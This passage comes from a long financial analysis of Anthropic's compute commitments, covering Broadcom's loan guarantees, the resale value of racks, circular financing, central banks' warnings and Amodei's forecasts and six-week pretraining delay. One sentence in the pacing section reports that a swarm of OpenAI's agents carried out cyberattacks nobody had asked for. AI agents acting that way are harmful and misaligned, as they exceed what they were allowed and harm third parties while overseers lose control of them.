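|---|---|
| Atlas | $0.8 billion |
| Junior lenders, June deal | $3 billion |
| Junior lenders, October deal | $13.5 billion |
| Broadcom, on its support for both deals | $14 billion |
| Broadcom, on its notes | Up to $22 billion |
| Senior lenders | Nothing, if Broadcom pays |

Broadcom could lose up to $36 billion, nearly as much as its operations generate in a year at the pace of its spring quarter. It would get some of that back from the restricted account and from whatever Anthropic had left.

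Without Anthropic's money, Fluidstack probably couldn't pay rent to the buildings' developers, so Google would have to cover it or end the leases. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that Google has also backed the leases on the Kentucky campus, and points out that this kind of support can also secure rights to the capacity. If Google took over a building where the June racks stood, it would control the power and floor space and would also be the most likely buyer of the racks. Broadcom would have to accept Google's price or pay to move them.

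The racks might keep running after a default, though. US bankruptcy law lets a reorganizing company keep the leases it wants, if it makes up the missed payments, and drop the others. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it would want to keep any racks that were earning money. Most of the losses would then come from the racks it no longer needed. Its creditors might take shares in the reorganized company instead of cash, leaving the old shareholders with little or nothing.

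### What a used rack is worth

The resale prices in the example are guesses, because nobody has yet sold a large batch of used TPU racks. Giudici of KBRA told Shao that custom TPUs are generally harder to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs, because they are made for a more specialized set of software and systems.

Broadcom's potential loss depends on whether the racks lose value faster than Anthropic pays off the debt. The table shows what Broadcom would owe on the October deal if Anthropic stopped paying, assuming the racks cost $60 billion, arrive together and lose the same percentage of their remaining value every year.

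| Yearly fall in value | Default after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 40% | $0 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $6 billion | $13 billion | $12 billion |

The junior lenders are much less protected. At a 30% yearly fall, they would lose about $9 billion of the $10.5 billion they would still be owed after two years.

The evidence on actual prices is mixed and comes mostly from Nvidia's chips. In June 2025 Amazon cut the hourly price of renting H100 chips by about 44%, roughly two years after it first offered them, which works out to a fall of about 25% a year. But in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving blocks of H200 chips, a slightly newer model, by about 15%. This suggests rents can recover when capacity is scarce, even for chips that are no longer new. Resale prices should usually fall faster than rents, because the buyer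 of an older chip also gets fewer years of use from it.

Accounting gives another rough guide to how quickly the hardware loses value. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, because AI technology was changing quickly. A rack written off evenly over five years would be on the books at 60% of its cost after two years, compared with 49% if its value fell by 30% a year.

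Anthropic's lenders have one advantage over some of CoreWeave's. Anthropic's rent is meant to repay the chip loans within the lease, so re-leasing matters only after a default. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Those lenders need CoreWeave to find new customers even if every current one pays in full. But Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, and no similar promise to use Anthropic's racks has been made public.

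The best argument for a high resale price is that Google or another TPU user would want chips already installed in a building with power. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid a premium for capacity at short notice. If Anthropic failed because a rival had taken its customers, that rival would need more compute, and Google could run the racks and rent them out.

This works better for a few racks than for all of them. Broadcom expects Anthropic to install 16 gigawatts of its chips by the end of 2028, and Anthropic rents more TPUs from Google. If Anthropic collapsed, the market would lose one of its largest TPU users just as that capacity became available. Google might gladly take the roughly 2.8 gigawatts in the two chip deals, but it would also have to find customers for its own idle TPUs. And if Anthropic had failed because demand for AI was falling everywhere, scarcity would no longer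 support the price.

### How one fall in demand reaches many companies

Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia told Shao that "separate contracts can transmit the same underlying demand shock across multiple balance sheets". He thinks guarantees can make each loan safer while the whole system becomes more concentrated and harder to assess.

Suppose ten lenders have each financed racks for a different AI company, and each would lose $4 if that company failed. A supplier guarantees all ten loans. If one AI company fails, the supplier pays the $4 out of its profits and the lender loses nothing. If demand for AI drops and six of the companies fail, the supplier owes $24 in the same year that it loses six customers. If it can't pay, six lenders lose money at once, and the other four lenders' guarantees are worthless.

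Broadcom's risk is more concentrated than that of the supplier in this example, because Anthropic is the only tenant in both of its chip deals. Broadcom could also lose more from missed sales than from its guarantees. If Anthropic were buying a third of the $230 billion of AI chips that Broadcom expects to sell in fiscal 2028, a default by Anthropic would reduce Broadcom's sales by about $77 billion a year. At a 50% margin, Broadcom would lose about $38 billion of profit before overheads each year, compared with a single payment of $14 billion to the lenders.

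Wall Street analysts nevertheless saw limited risk in the $43 billion guarantee and plenty of room for the shares to rise, according to 김 (2026), in *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다*. That view is reasonable if they think a default is unlikely, but it is a weaker guide to how bad the year of a default would be.

Losses can spread without a default. According to Schmedders, when S&P put a negative outlook on Meta, it also put one on the debt of two separate companies that had borrowed for Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas, because both companies depend on Meta. By the same reasoning, a downgrade of Broadcom would probably lower the ratings on the senior debt of both chip deals, even if Anthropic had never missed a payment.

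New projects would be affected too. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a paper on where the debt behind AI sits, argues that long-term contracts serve as a kind of credit. A contract raises a supplier's value, which lets the supplier borrow to build more. If investors begin to doubt that the customer will honor the contract, the process reverses. Nscale is an obvious example because it hopes to raise at least $30 billion, based largely on Anthropic's promised payments.

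Investors saw the effects of such links in November 2026, after Huang left Nvidia. According to *Meet Your Overlords* (Roach, 2026), in a single week Nvidia lost about $900 billion of market value, CoreWeave and Nebius each fell more than 20%, and the Nasdaq Composite index fell 10%. On 23 November Nvidia brought Huang back. Its shares rose 31.5% that day, and CoreWeave and Nebius each gained more than 20%.

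News of an SEC inquiry into Nvidia's accounts also came out during the week share prices fell, so concern about Nvidia's support for its customers was only one possible cause of the fall. Despite the fall, Anthropic listed its shares that week and raised more than it had planned.

Outsiders would struggle to trace the links in advance. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

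### Whose money pays for the compute

The economist Dean Baker (2026) argues in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* that much of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, for compute comes directly or indirectly from those two companies. He counts other investors' money as indirect funding because Amazon's and Alphabet's investments gave them the confidence to put it in. He sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising customer, but thinks people should discount the resulting sales.

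Sorting Anthropic's money by where it comes from gives a way to test this:

| Source | Amount | Does the money return to the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | No |
| Public investors, November 2026 | $91.6 billion | No |
| Seven suppliers, November 2026 | $26.0 billion | Partly, as Anthropic pays its bills |
| Amazon's and Google's remaining notes | Up to $35 billion | Probably a large part |
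| Broadcom's notes | Up to $42 billion | All of it, as rent |
| Investors in the two chip deals | About $98 billion | It goes to Broadcom, and Anthropic's rent repays them |

In the first half of 2026, compute cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue, Zinner reports, or about $9 billion. The total for the first nine months comes to about $18.8 billion. Customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion in that time, enough to cover its compute and leave $14 billion for other costs.

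Baker's accusation fits 2025 much better. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, so at least half of the bill had to come from investors or reserves, and Amazon was one of the main investors.

It could fit again later in the decade. The suppliers' November share purchases and remaining notes total $103 billion, or 23% of the $451.6 billion in costs that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030, so Anthropic has to get the other 77% from other sources.

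This test can miss circular financing that involves Anthropic's customers. If many of them are start-ups that pay for Claude with investors' money, some of the $33.2 billion also depends on the AI boom. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raises a similar concern about the industry as a whole, warning that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

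### The telecom boom

Equipment makers also lent to their customers during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. *In re Winstar Communications*, a 2009 US appeals court decision, describes one case. The telephone equipment maker Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a young phone company. Lucent then pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its sales targets. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more. The court made Lucent return about $188 million that Winstar had paid it a few months before the bankruptcy.

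Like Lucent, Broadcom lends to a customer whose orders it badly needs. If Broadcom's sales slowed, it might be tempted to offer Anthropic easier credit for racks Anthropic doesn't need.

So far, though, Anthropic has had too few chips, whereas Winstar bought equipment it couldn't yet use. Anthropic's revenue from customers also covers its current compute bill, and Broadcom has left most of the lending to banks and funds.

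In other respects the AI boom looks riskier. Fiber-optic cable can last for decades, so companies that bought unused cable cheaply after the crash could wait for demand to catch up, but TPUs would be out of date by then. The sums are also larger. A paper by Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of US economic output a year, a larger share than the telecom boom took, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*.

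The newsletter Fintech Brain Food finds the 2008 housing crisis a better comparison. Houses were still useful in 2008, but lenders had assumed too much about their future prices. The junior lenders face a similar risk, since they can lose most of their money even if the racks work perfectly. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, warns that investments which look separate may all depend on future demand for AI. But its author stress-tested the financing and concluded that the situation is not a repeat of 2008–09.

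### Central banks on AI debt

Three central banks put figures on these obligations in November 2026. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that AI companies had more than $3 trillion of obligations outside their balance sheets, and that these had grown faster than their recorded debt. He warned that complex financing could make it harder for investors to see who would bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). His colleague Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of bank supervision, similarly warned that it could be harder to judge whether the other side of a deal can pay.

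The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such commitments and saw parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

The Bank of England's figure is also just over $4 trillion, but it includes debt that companies do record, along with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. It measures exposure, and the Bank does not expect losses of that size. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

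In a calmer bulletin on the AI boom, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but said the boom can last only if AI companies' earnings meet investors' high expectations. It also noted that share prices had risen much further than the prices of AI companies' debt would suggest, so shareholders seemed more confident than lenders.

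The official totals don't include all of Anthropic's arrangements. The Bank of England's total covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, so it should include Google's guarantees for Anthropic's data centers. It does not include Broadcom's promises to the chip lenders, which are worth up to $72 billion.

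## Amodei's forecast and the decision of how much capacity to buy

Anthropic orders much of its capacity a year or two before it can use it, so its ability to pay depends on how well it predicts demand. Amodei expects AI to become far more capable in that time, but he is much less sure how soon customers will pay for it.

### What the "country of geniuses" would be

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and programming. It could do anything a person can do remotely with a computer and work by itself on one task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment.

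The chips that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. He repeated the definition in January 2026 and wrote that it could be one to two years away, though possibly much further. In a thought experiment about security, he asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, but he wasn't forecasting how many copies Anthropic will run.

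Training a model takes a large amount of compute for a limited time. Running it, which engineers call inference, takes compute for as long as anyone uses it, and the amount grows with the number of busy copies. Chips that are training the next model can't run copies of the current one at the same time, so a company that wants to sell the work of millions of copies while improving them needs capacity for both.

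Broadcom expects Anthropic to install 16 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2028. Divided among 50 million copies of a model, that is 320 watts per copy. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so each chip would have to run several copies at once, as chips already do for today's models.

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a gigawatt costs about $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's deals fit that range. Rent on the June chips is about $8 billion a year per gigawatt, and a building at Lake Mariner's rent adds about $1.8 billion, with electricity extra. At Amodei's prices, a copy of the model using 320 watts would cost $3,200 to $4,800 a year. Customers would presumably pay far more than that if it did the work of a Nobel Prize winner.

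### Why Anthropic didn't order more

Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could get. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but not about the revenue. He gave roughly even odds that the country of geniuses would arrive within one to three years, and at least 95% that it would arrive within ten. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, he said, or possibly as many as five. He compared the delay to the rollout of the Covid vaccine, which took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

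Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annualized $10 billion at the start of 2026. Amodei worked through what would happen if he ordered compute on the assumption that this would continue:

| | Revenue grows tenfold a year | Revenue grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| End of 2026 | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| End of 2027 | $1,000 billion | $250 billion |

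Amodei said nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if he ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion. At fivefold revenue growth, the compute bill would be four times revenue. He concluded that Anthropic should plan for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute and accept that it might have to turn customers away.

Patel was not fully convinced. He argued that a real country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for cautious corporate customers, because it could start its own companies or speed up AI research. Amodei replied that a rival spending $1 trillion a year would have some advantage over one spending $300 billion, but might go bankrupt before it benefited. His answer is persuasive, since rent is due every quarter and even a brilliant new drug company can take years to earn anything. Patel also pointed out that Amodei's purchases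 would suit someone who expected the industry to earn trillions in ten years. Amodei rejected that, saying he found it hard to see the industry not earning trillions before 2030.

### Buying too much and buying too little

Amodei also gave a deliberately simplified example of an AI company that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half of that compute to run models, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half for training and research. It has no other costs, so its profit is $50 billion. The middle row below shows his example, and the other two apply the same ratio to lower and higher demand.

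| Revenue | Compute for running models | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion loss |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

A company that buys too little compute looks very profitable, but it has hardly any left to develop its next model and may lose its customers later. If it buys too much, it can do plenty of research but might not survive the losses. Amodei added that returns to research diminish, so spare compute doesn't make up for missing revenue.

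Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, discussed the same problem in a May podcast interview, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026). He called it a "cone of uncertainty" because the range of possible demand widens the further ahead the company looks. Anthropic can correct small mistakes by moving compute around, but this only works with chips it already has. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs interchangeably, and its staff meet daily to divide capacity among model development, internal use and customers.

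Anthropic bought too little computing capacity in 2026. Amodei had told Patel that its purchases would cover strong growth but not a tenfold increase in revenue. Revenue then grew nearly tenfold. Annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter, and it will be about $89 billion in the fourth if it rises by the same amount again.

A company that runs short of compute can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere, possibly at a higher price, according to an analyst interviewed by Lauricella in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic did at least two of these. It used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, and many customers ran into limits. Patience, an industry analyst, cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed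 or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of those limits may reflect cheap subscriptions rather than a shortage of compute, but the gap between Claude and the other two is large.

Buying ahead had also helped Anthropic earlier in the year, when compute costs were a much smaller share of revenue than in 2025. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, attributes this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. If revenue fell, the same fixed costs would take up a larger share of it.

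### Next year's revenue and next year's bill

The table compares three possible revenue paths for the year to September 2027 with the $69.8 billion of commitments that, in early November, Anthropic expected to pay in that period. The first row is based on each new quarter adding $5.4 billion, as the third quarter of 2026 did. Excluding the donation charges, costs other than compute were about a third of third-quarter revenue, and they are held at that share throughout the table.

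| Added to revenue each quarter | Revenue for the year | Left after other costs | Compared with $69.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | $122 billion | $81 billion | $11 billion more |
| $2.7 billion | $95 billion | $63 billion | $7 billion less |
| Nothing | $68 billion | $45 billion | $25 billion less |

Anthropic would break even by adding about $3.7 billion a quarter, roughly two-thirds of what it added in the third quarter of 2026.

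The $11 billion surplus in the first row may be too high. If demand grew that fast, Anthropic would probably keep renting from SpaceX, and a full year of both SpaceX contracts could cost about $17 billion more than the $69.8 billion seems to include for them. That would turn the surplus into a shortfall of about $6 billion.

The shortfall in the last row is manageable because Anthropic had about $250 billion after its November share sales, ten times what it would need. It could also put off some payments, for example by paying part of its TPU rent in notes.

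A wrong forecast would matter more from late 2027, when commitments rise to an average of about $29 billion a quarter. By then, small differences in growth will have compounded for a year or more. The next table shows where different growth rates would take Anthropic by the third quarter of 2028, again assuming a third of revenue goes to other costs.

| Growth per quarter | Revenue in the third quarter of 2028 | Left for compute |
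|---|---|---|
| 0% | $17 billion | $11 billion |
| 10% | $36 billion | $24 billion |
| 15% | $52 billion | $35 billion |
| 20% | $73 billion | $49 billion |
| 25% | $101 billion | $67 billion |

If revenue grew 10% a quarter, Anthropic would be about $5 billion short of an average quarter's commitments, while at 15% it would have $6 billion to spare. Growing 25% instead of 20% would add $28 billion a quarter in revenue, almost as much as the whole compute bill. Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, so any of these rates would be a sharp slowdown.

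Even with no growth, Anthropic would have about $192 billion left after other costs from October 2026 to the end of 2030. Adding its $250 billion in reserves gives $442 billion, about $10 billion less than the $451.6 billion it expects its commitments to cost in that period, and the credit line could cover the shortfall. If revenue fell by 20% and stayed there while other costs didn't change, the shortfall would be about $67 billion.

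Amodei told Patel that things "would have to go pretty badly" for Anthropic to get into financial trouble. Anthropic has since signed hundreds of billions of dollars of new contracts, but it has also raised far more cash, so his claim still seems right for the contracts it has now. It would stop being true if Anthropic kept signing contracts at its 2026 pace and then stopped growing.

### Contracts that allow for a late forecast

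Suppose the customers Anthropic expects in 2028 don't arrive until 2029. Its arrangements would give it very different amounts of relief:

| Arrangement | What a year's delay in demand would mean |
|---|---|
| SpaceX contracts | Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda contracts | Anthropic can leave only if the supplier misses certain conditions |
| Chips ordered but not delivered | Rent starts when the racks arrive |
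| Chips not yet ordered | Anthropic owes nothing for them |
| Google and Amazon minimums | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Leases on delivered chips | Full rent |
| Rent paid in notes to Broadcom | Anthropic pays later, with interest |
| Building and power leases | Rent continues, in some cases for 20 years |

The SpaceX contracts are the only large ones that Anthropic can leave just because it doesn't need the capacity. Most of its other exits depend on a supplier failing to meet its terms. For example, Lambda had missed its lease deadline by 19 November, which Patience notes lets Anthropic end a $34.9 billion contract. If Lambda had met the deadline, Anthropic couldn't have used that exit, even if its own sales were weak.

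Staged deliveries help in a similar way, because Anthropic doesn't start paying for all the racks at once. But it can't count on the later racks being delayed. If Broadcom delivers on schedule and demand grows a year later than forecast, Anthropic pays a year of rent on chips it doesn't need.

Ordering chips as late as possible would give Anthropic more control, because chips cost much more than the buildings that house them. Judging by the debt on the Fluidstack sites and the June deal, a company that has secured a building but hasn't ordered the chips has committed to less than a quarter of the combined cost. It can wait for better evidence of demand before committing to the rest, but not for very long, because Broadcom has to order parts well before it delivers a rack.

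Broadcom's notes are more useful to Anthropic if customers arrive a little late than if they never arrive. Postponing $42 billion of rent by a year would add about $3.9 billion of interest, which Anthropic could easily afford if the customers then came. Otherwise, it would owe both the original rent and the interest.

The fixed payments also grow while Anthropic waits. Cape Fear Advisors found that one table in the filing lists $29.2 billion of longer-term commitments for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, an increase of about half. The table leaves out leases that haven't started and deals that Anthropic signed later.

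### Slowing down on purpose

Revenue could also come late because Anthropic decides to slow down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He did not propose to stop training models.

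On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to protect the trained model from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

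Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and that it would postpone the pretraining further if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

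None of this reduces what Anthropic pays for compute, which is about $4.6 billion over six weeks at the third-quarter rate. But it can still use the chips for safety research or for customers who keep running into limits. A short delay in pretraining could even reduce how much short-term compute it needs.

The larger cost would come later, from the delay in getting the new model to customers. If this delayed all of Anthropic's revenue growth by six weeks, and revenue was growing by $5.4 billion a quarter, a year's revenue would be about $10 billion lower. The paused releases could reduce revenue sooner.

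A longer slowdown would also cost more the later it happened. If revenue stayed flat for the year to September 2027, Anthropic would use about $25 billion of its reserves. From then until the end of 2030, it would use an average of about $72 billion in a year of flat revenue. Anthropic can therefore afford to slow down much more easily now than in 2028, although it forecasts that later models will be more dangerous.

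However, revenue could keep growing even if progress on models slows. Amodei himself says businesses take years to make full use of a new AI model, so they could keep finding uses for current models throughout a pause while Anthropic worked on safety. Growth is less likely if Anthropic pauses alone, since its customers can leave for a competitor with a better model.

Mowshowitz found this concern in the S-1. As he reads it, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but wanted any broader slowdown to apply to the whole industry. He also says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Five weeks later Anthropic announced the delay without waiting for anyone else, so it was willing to do somewhat more alone than he had concluded from the filing.

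The delay was still short, though Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argued that readers should also count Anthropic's other sacrifices, especially moving so many researchers to safety work.

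Critics doubt that a company in Anthropic's position can be trusted to set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published before the filing became public, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing an IPO while Amodei called for caution. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was sincere. His argument concerns market share and investors, but the filing's commitments strengthen it, because Anthropic now needs growth to pay its bills as well as to please shareholders.

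Mowshowitz's main complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a race to be responsible, which encourages others to race too. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says it doesn't always. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (2026) that Amodei had admitted in February that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

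Anthropic's shareholders would find it hard to prevent a pause. The founders hold a special share that, in Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, lets them largely run the company indefinitely. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against shareholders' returns. Neither arrangement changes what Anthropic owes its suppliers and landlords, who can't forbid a pause but can still demand payment during one.

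Amodei hopes that governments and companies will agree on a common pace, which would let developers slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Losing customers to rivals during a pause is probably the larger risk for Anthropic, and such an agreement would prevent it. But every company would still owe rent on the capacity it had ordered for faster growth, so those with the largest commitments and the smallest reserves would have the most reason to oppose a strict limit.

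Amodei thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. If it stopped only training new models, it could keep selling its existing ones and pay rent from that income for some time. If it had to withdraw those too, it would lose most of its income and still owe about $715 billion under its firm contracts.
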